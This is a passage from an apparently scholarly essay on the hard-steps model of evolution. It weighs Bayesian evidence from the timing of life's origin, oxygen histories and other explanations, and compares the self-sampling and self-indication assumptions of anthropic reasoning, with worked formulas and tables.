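Of the four transitions, only the origin of life came soon after it became possible, so its date is the most likely to be evidence of an easy step. Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...?*, compare the origin of life to winning a daily lottery with unknown odds. If a gambler picked at random from those who won at least once in twelve days had won within the first three, that suggests the odds are fairly good, even though everyone in the group was a winner. They estimate that life took at most 600 million years to appear on Earth, and conclude with 95% confidence that it arises on more than 13% of similar planets within about a billion years.

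Most of that confidence came from the prior, which treated every value of $q$, the chance that life appears within the first 600 million years, as equally probable from 0 to 1. Brewer (2008) points out in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that this makes a chance between 49% and 51% just as plausible as one between 0 and 2%, and gives almost no weight to chances like one in a million. With the same prior and no information about when life began, one could already be 95% sure that life arises on at least about 10% of such planets. The evidence from Earth raised that bound to 13%.

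Brewer used a prior that gives equal weight to each power of ten and found that the data favour an expected time of about 0.25 billion years, his estimate of how long life took to arise. But the likelihood flattens out beyond about 2 billion years. Life's early start would make us "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so" if life were so rare that it arose only on Earth.

*Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, by the astrophysicists David Spiegel and Edwin Turner, treats the oldest trace of life as evidence only that life had begun by then. Let $\Delta t_1$ be the time from when Earth became habitable to that trace, and $\Delta t_2$ the time within which life had to begin for anyone to be here now. If life starts easily, it is practically certain to begin within $\Delta t_1$. If it almost never starts, the chance that it began within $\Delta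 t_1$, given that it began within $\Delta t_2$, is $\Delta t_1/\Delta t_2$. The evidence therefore favours the hypothesis that life starts easily by a factor of about $\Delta t_2/\Delta t_1$.

That factor depends on how long intelligence needs to evolve. It is 15 if life took up to 0.2 billion years to begin and had 3 billion available, but only 1.1 if life took up to 0.8 billion and had 0.9 billion, in which case the early start is almost no evidence. Using the more favourable dates and a log-uniform prior from 0.001 to 1,000 origins per billion years, Spiegel and Turner found a 12% chance that the rate is below one per billion years, down from 50% in the prior. If the prior extends down to $10^{-22}$ per billion years, roughly one origin in the observable universe, the chance rises to nearly 40%.

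They had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats that as unknown too, with one rate for the origin of life and another for the change from life to intelligence. He compares two extremes, one in which life starts almost at once and one in which it almost never starts. Whatever the rate for intelligence, and provided the trace of life is early enough, the dates favour easy life by at least

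$$\frac{L}{2t_L},$$

where $t_L$ is the time from when Earth became habitable to the first evidence of life. If life and intelligence are both very slow, their two dates fall at random in the window, and the chance that the earlier one lands in its first $t_L$ years is about $2t_L/L$. If life is easy, an early start is certain.

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) updates the result with a newer date of 4.2 billion years ago for the last common ancestor of all living things. (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter.) The figures below use a window of 5.3 billion years.

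| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | Minimum odds for easy life |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, Australia | 3.47 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Stromatolites (layered microbial structures), Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Disputed carbon traces in a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor, dated from genes | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

Statisticians often call odds above 10 to 1 "strong evidence", and the new date is the first to give odds that high. Kipping shows that with this date the odds stay above 11 to 1 however long Earth remains habitable, but he warns that closer study may show the date is wrong. At the later end of the date's 95% range, 4.09 billion years ago, the odds drop to 8.4 to 1.

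The number of later steps matters more. Flambaum, in a *Comment* on the lottery argument, points out that if humans required many improbable steps after the first cell, the first cell had to appear early however improbable it was. He took the early start as a sign of about ten steps rather than of easy life. Kipping's minimum allows for only one slow step after the origin of life. If there were four, making five in all, life would begin within 0.2 billion years in about 18% of the histories that produce observers. The odds for easy life would then be about 5.6 to 1 instead of 13 to 1. That is still modest evidence that life starts easily, but someone with a strong theoretical reason to think life almost impossible could reasonably continue to think so.

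Researchers have also disagreed over which likelihood is correct. In the simple model with one rate, Brewer's 2008 paper cuts the distribution off at the present, on the grounds that life must have begun before anyone could observe it. A simplified version of Kipping's approach cuts it off at the end of the window. Brewer and colleagues later showed that the two are compatible. For $N$ habitable planets, with $t$ the time life took to begin and $t_{\text{now}}$ the present, their full likelihood is proportional to

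$$\left(1-e^{-N\lambda L}\right) \times \frac{1-e^{-\lambda t_{\text{now}}}}{1-e^{-\lambda L}} \times \frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda t}}{1-e^{-\lambda t_{\text{now}}}}.$$

The last factor is Brewer's original likelihood, which applies if we take the present date as given. Multiplying it by the middle factor gives the version that runs to the end of the window, which applies if we also count the present date as evidence. The choice makes little difference when the present is at 4.5 billion years and the window is 5.5 billion, since the second version then favours fast rates only 1.2 times as much as the first.

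The first factor, which is new, is the chance that life arises on at least one of the $N$ planets. It comes from a rule that Brewer and colleagues call full indexical conditioning, and it counts against only those rates so slow that there would probably be no life anywhere. They conclude that life's early start does not rule out pessimistic rates.

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, argues that this approach leaves out evidence, because the existence of life on Earth already favours an easy origin. He objects to setting the probability of life on Earth at 1 on every hypothesis just because we know it happened. After seeing a coin land heads three times, we can still ask how probable that was before the tosses, and he asks the same about life on the early Earth. He takes life to be nearly certain if its origin is easy and less than 10% likely if it is hard, which turns even odds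 into a probability above 91% for an easy origin. The cases differ, however, because people can see a coin land tails but could never observe that their own planet never had life. Counting one's existence as evidence is close to adopting the self-indication assumption, so the 91% is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects that assumption.

### Easy life and hard intelligence

Even if life starts easily, later steps toward intelligence may be unlikely. If life arose on every suitable planet but only one in $10^{20}$ of those planets produced complex cells, intelligence would be at least that rare. Lineweaver and Davis, who were optimistic that life is common, accepted that intelligent life may still be rare.

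Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran a version that leaves out the origin of life and counts only complex cells and intelligence as uncertain steps. The probability of a better than 1% chance is then 0.012, higher than the 0.0022 they found with life included but still far below the prior of 0.42. If life began 4.2 billion years ago instead of 3.8 billion, evolution took 400 million years longer to get from the first cells to humans.

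Kipping's estimate for intelligence is much less pessimistic than that of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. In his 2020 analysis, he rejects the idea that intelligence normally evolves very quickly, but finds that extremely slow rates are favoured over the average of all rates by only about 3 to 2. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the priors. Kipping objects that the bounds of a log-uniform prior are arbitrary, so he puts his prior on the fraction of reruns of Earth's history that would succeed. His preferred prior gives only about a 6% chance that this fraction is below 1%, and less than a one in a million chance that it is below 1 in $10^{12}$. The prior that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for their two-step chain gives those possibilities 58% and 34%.

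## Explanations of the timing that need no improbable steps

The calculations so far assume that once a step becomes possible, its chance of happening in any given million years stays constant. Earth scientists have reason to doubt this, since for about 90% of the planet's history the air probably held too little oxygen for people to live. Carter rejected the idea that intelligence usually evolves quickly because he could think of no reason why it would then have taken so long on Earth. Mills and colleagues think the slow change in Earth's surface may be that reason. They suggest that there may be no hard steps, that each major transition could not happen until conditions permitted it, and that humans evolved late because the air took so long to become breathable. They "do not claim to have successfully falsified" Carter's model, and offer theirs as a testable alternative.

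### Five steps and four gaps

An explanation without improbable steps has to account for the dates of the five usual candidates for hard steps: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. If each is dated by its oldest undisputed trace, the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years. The shortest is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest 1.1 to 1.4 billion, depending partly on which fossils count as the first complex cells. Mills and colleagues accept that this regularity looks like support for hard steps.

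The support is weak, because the model predicts even spacing only on average. Four gaps of 0.84 billion years span 3.36 billion. If the first and last steps stay where they are, the model scatters the other three at random between them, and the chance that every gap is at least $g$ billion years long is

$$\left(1-\frac{4g}{3.36}\right)^3.$$

This is about 7% for a shortest gap of 0.5 billion years and 2% for 0.6 billion, so Earth's transitions are more evenly spaced than the model predicts. That isn't strong evidence against the model either, because the dates are minimum ages and some writers have used even spacing to choose candidate transitions. A series of environmental changes could also produce regular or irregular gaps, so we can't use the spacing to choose between the two explanations.

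### The oxygen that each step needed

For the last three steps, Mills and colleagues compare the oxygen each one needed with the history of the air.

| Step | Minimum oxygen, as a share of today's level | When the air reliably held that much |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | From about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed, but not before the Great Oxidation Event |
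| Humans | 53–59% | From 420–400 million years ago |
| Open fires, and so industry | 88% | From about the same time as humans |

The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. The figure for animals is much less certain. By some estimates the air held enough oxygen hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils, in which case oxygen does not explain the delay. But it could still explain it if a little oxygen holds back multicellular bodies more than none, as an experiment with yeast suggests. Clusters of yeast cells grew much larger with no oxygen and with 72% of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27%. Unlike yeast, however, the ancestors of animals probably had whip-like flagella that could stir fresh water towards their cells.

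Oxygen can't explain the dates of the other two steps, because both happened before the air contained much of it. Life could not begin until there were oceans, and perhaps not until the heaviest asteroid impacts had ended. Heat may have delayed photosynthesis. Modern cyanobacteria stop growing at 70 to 73°C, and some chemical evidence suggests that early seas were hotter than 70°C. But many climate models put them at 0 to 40°C, in which case heat would not explain the delay. This possibility is a serious weakness in the account, since nearly all the later oxygen came from photosynthesis. If photosynthesis was itself a hard step, most planets with life would never get the oxygen that complex cells, animals and people need.

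### Why an event may look unique

Biologists call an innovation that appears to have evolved only once an evolutionary singularity (the term is unrelated to the "technological singularity"). They often take uniqueness as a sign that an innovation was improbable. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so hardly anyone counts them as a hard step. Mills and colleagues describe three ways a probable event could still look unique.

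Steps that seem to have happened only once may have happened more often, with later extinctions removing the evidence. More than a billion years ago, a complex cell took in a cyanobacterium whose descendants became the chloroplasts of algae and plants. Biologists widely believed this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had acquired a different cyanobacterium in the same way only 90 to 140 million years ago. Its photosynthetic group has three known species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the group had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise it as a separate origin. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that events thought to have happened only once are concentrated before 540 million years ago, the period whose small lineages are most likely to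 have vanished without trace. Four of the five candidate steps are that old.

Established organisms can also prevent later competitors from taking hold. Bacteria evolved ways to get energy from light at least twice, once using pigments based on retinal and once using chlorophyll. One system gets more energy from each unit of light, and the other gets more from each unit of protein. Together they may leave no niche for a third system, even if one could otherwise evolve easily.

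The third possibility is that an innovation destroys the conditions in which it arose. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen. Its descendants then added oxygen to the air, so life could no longer start in the same way, even if it had once started easily.

A simple calculation shows how much these possibilities matter. If a step has an expected time $\beta$, the chance that it happens again within a further time $\tau$ is

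$$1-e^{-\tau/\beta}.$$

A step with an expected time of 1 billion years has an 86% chance of happening again within 2 billion years. If nothing hid or blocked a second origin, we would therefore be about seven times as likely to find only one origin for a nearly impossible step as for this one. If the first success always blocked later ones, we would find only one origin however hard the step was, so its uniqueness would not be evidence of difficulty. The three mechanisms can therefore remove a reason to think a step was hard, but they do not show that any of the steps was easy.

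### Carter's argument with a later start

In Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), Mills points out that humans appeared relatively quickly once the air was suitable. To see what difference this makes, we can treat everything between the first breathable air and humans as a single step. If that air arrived 0.4 billion years ago and Earth has another billion habitable years, this step has a window of 1.4 billion years, and humans arrived less than a third of the way through it. As before, each figure in the table compares the probability of humans arriving when they did, given the expected time for the step, with the probability if the step were almost impossible.

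| Expected time (billion years) | Window of 5.5 billion years, humans after 4.5 billion | Window of 1.4 billion years, humans after 0.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.55 | 0.003 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| $10^{1000}$ | 1 | 1 |

Carter's evidence against quick evolution mostly disappears if the clock starts later. When it starts with the planet, the observed timing is some 350 times less probable if evolution was expected to take 0.55 billion years than if it was nearly impossible. With the later start, the timing is slightly more probable under the 0.55-billion-year expectation. But even the best-fitting rate makes the timing only 1.34 times as probable as near-impossibility does, which would move someone evenly divided between the two from 50% to 57% in favour of the faster rate.

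AI forecasters may therefore learn very little from the dates about how hard it is to find intelligence by search. If Mills and colleagues are right, changes to the planet's surface took up much of the 4 billion years, and engineers do not have to repeat them. The date at which humans arrived would then not be evidence that evolution had trouble producing intelligence, or that the search was easy, because observers would find themselves at about this date in both cases.

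Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran a similar test with two steps. They assumed that vertebrates could not move onto land until oxygen rose about 0.8 billion years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates had reached land, 0.34 billion years ago. This made faster rates more plausible, but over 60% of the probability still fell on rates that give intelligence less than a 1 in $10^{12}$ chance. Those rates had 34% of the probability under the prior alone and 75% in their chain of life and intelligence without the oxygen limit. Late oxygen therefore doesn't rule out extremely slow rates, but the result gives someone with a more hopeful prior little reason to abandon it.

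They also object that any rival explanation must account for the slow arrival of complex cells and other early transitions, as well as the late arrival of humans. Oxygen explains the timing of complex cells fairly well, since they appear in the fossil record after the Great Oxidation Event. It explains the timing of animals less well, because researchers dispute how much oxygen animals needed.

### Whether the air changed by luck

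Explaining the delay by oxygen raises Carter's puzzle in another form, because the time a planet takes to fill its air with oxygen has no obvious connection to the time its star keeps it habitable. If most planets would take far longer to do so than they stay habitable, getting enough oxygen in time would itself be an improbable step, though a geological one. Observers would then live only on the exceptions, and would tend to find that their air had become breathable late.

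Mills and colleagues recognise this possibility. They argue that once photosynthesis had evolved, the Great Oxidation Event was probably only a matter of time, although the accounts they cite put the wait at anywhere from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions. Horne, Goldblatt and Kump suggest in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* that it may have been longer still. Photosynthesis may have begun 3.5 billion years ago, 1.1 billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and they write that the mechanisms controlling the length of the delay "remain unknown". Without knowing what set the delay on Earth, we can't tell whether a typical planet would take less time or run out of time. A planet of different size or composition might build up oxygen much sooner than Earth did, or might consume it as fast as its organisms produced it.

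Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that an account without hard steps can be defended, but keeps the hard steps and adds environmental delays. He suggests that photosynthesis and complex cells were improbable, and that each set off slow changes that had to finish before the next step could happen. Photosynthesis took about half a billion years to change the air. Complex cells took a billion or more to diversify into algae, fungi and the ancestors of animals, and their spread onto land may have helped cause the severe ice ages that preceded large animals. Like any fixed delay, these reduce the number of hard steps that best fits the time when humans appeared. If humans appeared 80% of the way through a window of 5.7 billion years, that number is four without delays and about 2.7 with delays totalling 1.5 billion years.

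Watson counts the origin of humans as one of these steps because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. But as the table above shows, a wait that long is also unremarkable if the expected time is half a billion years. His stronger point is that a step can be both delayed and hard, so evidence that a lack of oxygen delayed a step doesn't show that the step was easy once oxygen was available.

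### Catastrophes instead of oxygen

Some astronomers have proposed that disasters, such as bursts of gamma rays from exploding stars, kept setting life back until they became less frequent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested whether such disasters could explain the timing without hard steps. They modelled five transitions that each take about a tenth of Earth's habitable lifetime, so that without disasters a planet has a 97% chance of completing all five. They then added disasters that undo the last three transitions and become rarer over time.

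In the model the last transitions come late, as on Earth, but the first two happen early because the disasters don't affect them. Earth's history fits this badly. Gamma-ray bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, yet complex cells took well over a billion years to appear in the oceans, and complex animals took about another billion. If disasters had been the main obstacle on land, the fossil record should also show vertebrates repeatedly colonising land and dying out there. Instead, vertebrates first appear on land about 340 million years ago. The slow evolution in the oceans isn't an objection to the oxygen explanation, since low oxygen affects life in the sea too.

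Disasters can still affect the timing when some steps are hard, because observers should find that the steps a disaster could have undone happened in quick succession. Watson argued in 2008 that at most one of the three transitions that led to the genetic code could have been hard, because all three happened within Earth's first few hundred million years. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall show that all three could have been hard if early life remained fragile until it had completed them, so a short gap between two steps doesn't prove that the second was easy.

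### Codes that need their own readers

A change in the environment may not help if the main obstacle lies in the transition itself. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that this was true of the genetic code and symbolic language. Carter suggested similar candidates in 1983, but neither the genetic code nor language is a separate step in the list of five that Mills and colleagues examined.

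The difficulty is that a code is useless without something to read it. Cells read their genes with molecular machinery, and the genes contain the instructions for building that machinery. If $C$ is the code and $I$ its interpreter, the code specifies the interpreter, $I=f(C)$, and the organism that depends on the interpreter preserves and copies the code, $C=g(I)$. A working system has to satisfy both conditions at once:

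$$C=g(f(C)).$$

Prokopenko and colleagues use the term "algorithmic bottleneck" for the stage at which such a system must come together. Language is similarly circular, because words convey meaning only to people who share the rules for interpreting them, and people learn and pass on many of those rules through language.

Prokopenko and colleagues use games to explain why a population might fail to make an evolutionary transition. In the Stag Hunt, a player can catch a hare alone or join a partner to catch a stag. Suppose a hare is worth 3, a shared stag is worth 5 to each hunter, and hunting a stag alone yields nothing. If a fraction $x$ of the population hunts stags, a stag hunter can expect $5x$, which beats the hare only when $x$ is above 0.6. Below that, cooperation dies out. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that the origins of the genetic code and of language each combined this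 kind of problem with the need to agree on signals, leaving only a narrow path to success.

The conjecture gives a reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't include an estimate of how unlikely success is. A tipping point alone doesn't make success rare. For example, if a shared stag were worth 30, cooperation would spread once more than a tenth of the population hunted stags. Showing that the genetic code was a hard step would require realistic payoffs and starting conditions for early chemistry, which nobody has.

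Their argument does weaken the case that early transitions were easy. Chemical networks that worked well without a code might have become so dependent on their existing chemistry that they could no longer develop one. The transition would then happen early or not at all, so its early date on Earth would not show that it was easy. They also distinguish a species' capacity for language from the chance that natural selection will produce language in that species. If that chance is small because a population must agree on a code from scratch, it may tell us little about how hard language is for engineers, who can train a machine on a language that people already share.

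### Findings that would separate the models

In the *Nautilus* article, the physicist Paul Davies judged the case "far from proven either way". Mills and colleagues propose to work out in more detail what conditions each transition needed and compare them with the geological record. If the air held enough oxygen for animals long before they evolved, a lack of oxygen could not explain the delay. The explanation would be stronger if studies repeatedly found that animals need more oxygen than the early air contained.

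Evidence of a second origin would be more decisive. Some fossils from between 2.5 and 0.54 billion years ago are hard to classify, and Mills and colleagues suggest that many of them may come from separate mergers of simpler cells that produced complex cells like ours. Observers needed only one such merger to exist, so the selection effect would not explain a second. Finding one would practically rule out that the step normally takes trillions of years. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that the step is difficult, because other origins can disappear or never get started.

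Studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars offers a test that doesn't depend on Earth's history, and astronomers on Earth would exist whatever those atmospheres contained.

| Hard step | What astronomers should find on Earth-like planets |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | Few signs of life of any kind |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | Perhaps many planets with simple life, but very few with oxygen-rich air |
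| None | Many planets with life, oxygen-rich air on older ones, and signs of technology on those old enough |

Watson expects astronomers to find at most the gases of simple, oxygen-free life. He suggests that oxygen from photosynthesis on another planet might refute the hard-steps hypothesis, though astronomers would first have to rule out sources other than life. Finding methane alongside the oxygen would help, since the two gases react with each other and something must keep replacing them. But oxygen from photosynthesis would refute only versions of the hypothesis in which photosynthesis, or an earlier step, is hard. Complex cells or human-level intelligence could still be extremely rare on planets with plenty of oxygen. Astronomers would need to find signs of technology to test those later steps, or survey enough old, oxygen-rich planets that finding no such signs would be informative.

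## Self-sampling and self-indication: two rules with different verdicts

Until astronomers find signs of life elsewhere, estimates of how easily intelligence evolves depend partly on whether our own existence counts as evidence that it evolves easily. Carter thought we can learn very little from our existence, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues followed him in their main calculations. Their approach fits the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Supporters of the self-indication assumption (SIA) treat our existence as evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and in this case it would outweigh nearly everything in the fossil record.

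### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two rules with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, and numbers the rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows this, but nobody can see or talk to anyone else. You are one of these people. What should you believe about the coin before you see your room number, and after you learn that it is one of the first ten?

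Under SSA, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in your reference class. Suppose the class contains everyone in the rooms. Before you see the number, heads and tails are equally probable, because everyone in the class has the same evidence as you whichever way the coin fell. The number changes this. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. The probability of heads is now

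$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}.$$

Under SIA, your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they predict. Tails would produce a hundred times as many people as heads, so you start out thinking tails is a hundred times as probable. Your room number then favours heads by the same factor, which leaves heads and tails equally probable.

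| Probability of heads | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see your room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After you find it is one of the first ten | 100/101 | 1/2 |

In general, let $p(w)$ be the prior probability of a possible world $w$. Let $n(w)$ be the number of people in it with exactly your evidence, and $r(w)$ the number of observers in your reference class. The posterior probabilities are then

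$$\text{SSA: } P(w) \propto p(w)\,\frac{n(w)}{r(w)}, \qquad \text{SIA: } P(w) \propto p(w)\,n(w).$$

The second formula does not depend on the reference class. Under SIA, a larger class makes a world more probable because it includes more observers, but less probable by the same factor because a smaller share of them have your evidence.

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), the cosmologist Ken Olum defends SIA by comparing two experiments on a large pool of volunteers. In the first, the experimenter tosses a coin and picks ten volunteers at random if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Anyone picked should think tails a hundred times as probable as heads. In the second, the experimenter has already decided to include you and picks only the others at random, so being included tells you nothing about the coin. SIA treats coming into existence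 like the first experiment, and SSA treats it like the second. Olum prefers the first because it treats everyone alike. In the second, the experimenter can guarantee places to at most ten people, because the coin may land heads, so if a thousand take part, at least 990 of them were picked at random.

The comparison has a weakness, which is that there was no pool of people waiting to exist. Two of Olum's other arguments don't need such a pool. Suppose God flips a fair coin and creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads. As that smaller number shrinks towards zero, the probability of heads under SIA shrinks smoothly with it. Under SSA, the probability stays at 1/2 as long as heads would create at least one person, but drops to zero if heads would create nobody.

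In the second argument, God creates both groups. Everyone agrees that a person in one of the first ten rooms is then equally likely to belong to either. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both outcomes of a quantum coin toss happen, so God would have created both groups. Anyone who follows SSA must therefore decide which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct before choosing between 1/2 and 100/101. Bostrom and Ćirković accept in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that the interpretations can lead to different conclusions, and suggest that this could in principle help to test the interpretations.

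### The two rules applied to Earth

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth cannot alone distinguish Non-hard Intelligence, where it evolves on most planets with life, from Hard Intelligence, where it evolves on 1 in $10^{1000}$. Whichever hypothesis is true, everyone in the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Only more detailed evidence, such as the dates of the evolutionary transitions and the abilities of other animals, can distinguish them.

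This holds only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe. Otherwise, if Hard Intelligence were true, there would almost certainly be no observers, and SSA would count against it nearly as heavily as SIA does. But someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the universe is that large need only halve the odds on Hard Intelligence.

Under SIA, our existence alone is strong evidence for Non-hard Intelligence. For the same number of planets with life, there would be about $10^{1000}$ times as many people like us on Non-hard Intelligence as on Hard Intelligence, so SIA multiplies the odds in its favour by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. SIA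 also counts heavily against less extreme forms of scepticism. It favours the hypothesis that civilisations arise on 1 planet in 10 over the hypothesis that they arise on 1 in $10^{20}$ by a factor of $10^{19}$.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reran their model under SIA by weighting each combination of rates by its chance of producing intelligence. This ruled out the extremely slow rates that had dominated their main results. For a single step with rate $\lambda$, completed at time $t$, the likelihood under SSA is $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ divided by the chance that the step happens before the window closes. The division corrects for the selection effect, and SIA undoes it by multiplying by the same chance. That leaves $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$, which approaches zero as $\lambda$ does, whereas the SSA likelihood levels off.

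The table shows the result for an arrival 4.5 billion years into a 5.5-billion-year window. Each column shows how well different expected times fit under one rule, scaled so that the best fit is 1.

| Expected time of the step (billion years) | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 4.5 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| $10^{1000}$ | 1 | practically 0 |

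With a log-uniform prior that has an upper bound of $10^{10}$ billion years, the chance that the step normally takes more than 100 billion years is about 85% under SSA and about 4% under SIA. Extending the prior to longer times would raise the SSA figure but barely affect the SIA figure, so SIA also removes much of the dependence on the prior that makes the original estimates hard to trust.

### Why SIA does not favour the easiest evolution

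The table shows that hypotheses on which intelligence evolves very quickly do badly under both rules, even under SIA. SIA favours worlds with more observers who have our evidence, and that evidence includes the late arrival of intelligence on Earth. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, more planets would have civilisations, but very few would get their first one only after 4.5 billion years. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this favours an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years and evolves on many living planets but not all.

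We also see no sign of other civilisations. If they were common and tended to spread, one might have settled Earth before humans evolved, or at least become visible to us. SIA favours a universe with many civilisations, which conflicts with this lack of evidence. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) calls the conflict an "SIA-fueled version of the Fermi paradox", although astronomers have searched for only a small part of the possible signals. The conflict is less severe if we count only observers who, like us, see no other civilisations. SIA then favours worlds where civilisations are common but rarely become visible to one another, perhaps because interstellar travel is impractical or because they destroy themselves first. Shulman and Bostrom note that even someone who started with only 0.1% confidence in such explanations would end up preferring them to the view that intelligence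 is extremely rare.

According to the simulation argument, if computer simulations of brains could be conscious, advanced civilisations might create far more simulated people with our experiences than ever lived on planets like Earth. Without SIA, we can doubt that we are simulated because we doubt the argument's assumptions. But under SIA, even a small initial probability that those assumptions are true becomes overwhelming if the simulated population would be large enough. The silent sky might then be part of the simulation, so it would no longer be good evidence about how many civilisations exist.

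The number of people like us would then depend more on how much computing civilisations do than on how many planets produce them. Once intelligence evolves often enough for civilisations to claim most of the resources suitable for computing, evolving more often adds few people like us. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA, intelligence could evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not so rarely that most of those resources go unused. They add that this reasoning favours AI directly, because advanced AI would make it easier to create huge simulated populations. Someone who follows SIA this far no longer relies much on the history of life on Earth.

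### Who counts as an observer

SSA requires a choice of who belongs in the reference class. Olum uses another version of the coin toss to show how much can depend on this choice. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten humans. If it lands tails, he creates ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You are human. If the reference class includes chimpanzees, the probability of heads is 100/101, because most observers on tails would have been chimpanzees. If it includes only humans, the probability is 1/2. Under SIA it is 1/2 either way. Olum finds it strange that the answer should depend on the mental capacities of chimpanzees when you know you aren't one.

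The choice of reference class can also change what SSA implies about Earth. Suppose that simple animals live on most planets with life, whether or not intelligence is hard to evolve, and that the reference class includes them. On Hard Intelligence, nearly all observers are simple animals on planets without a civilisation, and the fraction of observers who are human-level is about $10^{1000}$ times smaller than on Non-hard Intelligence. SSA would therefore count against Hard Intelligence about as strongly as SIA does. The result that the existence of human intelligence is no evidence either way holds only if the reference class excludes these animals.

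We can't use SSA to learn from ordinary discoveries if we try to avoid choosing a reference class by including only people with exactly our own evidence. If the class includes only observers who know of echolocation, everyone in it has made that discovery, however rare echolocation is. Earth's bats are then no longer evidence that echolocation is common.

Bostrom and Ćirković reply with a more flexible theory that Bostrom had developed. It applies to observers at particular moments, and the reference class can change with what a person knows at the time. This lets them reject some of SSA's stranger results without accepting SIA. They consider the reference class partly a matter of judgement, like a prior. People would have to use judgement to apply the rule, but this means that two reasonable people with the same fossil evidence and the same priors about evolution could disagree by a factor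 of $10^{1000}$.

Some of those stranger results concern the future. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe*, explores several "bizarre prima facie consequences" of SSA, including apparent psychic powers. In an example that Olum gives, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would damage Earth without killing everyone. Humanity resolves that if the star explodes, it will colonise space and so greatly increase the number of people who ever live. Suppose the increase would be a thousandfold. If the star explodes, we are then among a very small early fraction of humanity, and under SSA the probability of an explosion drops from 90% to

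$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The resolution would have this effect even if the star had already exploded and its light had not yet reached us. (The Doomsday argument, that humanity will probably end soon because otherwise we would be unusually early, has the same structure.) Under SIA, the larger population makes an explosion a thousand times more probable, and the estimate returns to 90%.

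In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković defends SSA against this charge. He argues that influencing the past is a paradox only if someone could use the influence to prevent its own cause, which nobody could do here. He also points out that the probabilities reflect our ignorance and are not physical properties of the star. These arguments show that the conclusion is consistent, but it's hard to believe that a resolution about space colonies is better evidence about a star than astronomers' measurements of it.

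Another argument for SIA compares people who die with people who never existed. Suppose God always creates a thousand people and, if the coin lands heads, kills those in rooms 11 to 1,000 before anyone has seen a room number. Everyone survives on tails but only 1% survive on heads, so under both SSA and SIA a survivor should think tails a hundred times as probable as heads. In the original version, those 990 people never exist if the coin lands heads, and the probability of heads under SSA is 1/2. The argument is that both versions should get the same answer, because the same number of people remain in each and they know equally little about their rooms.

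A supporter of SSA can answer that survivors have learned something, since they were alive beforehand and might have died, whereas nobody exists before being created to wonder whether it will happen. As with the volunteers, the dispute depends on whether it makes sense for you to say that you might never have existed. If it does, your existence is new information that needs explaining, and SIA follows naturally; otherwise, SSA is easier to defend.

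### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom and Ćirković's story of the Presumptuous Philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates that fit the evidence equally well. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because by SIA the second theory is already a trillion times as probable as the first.

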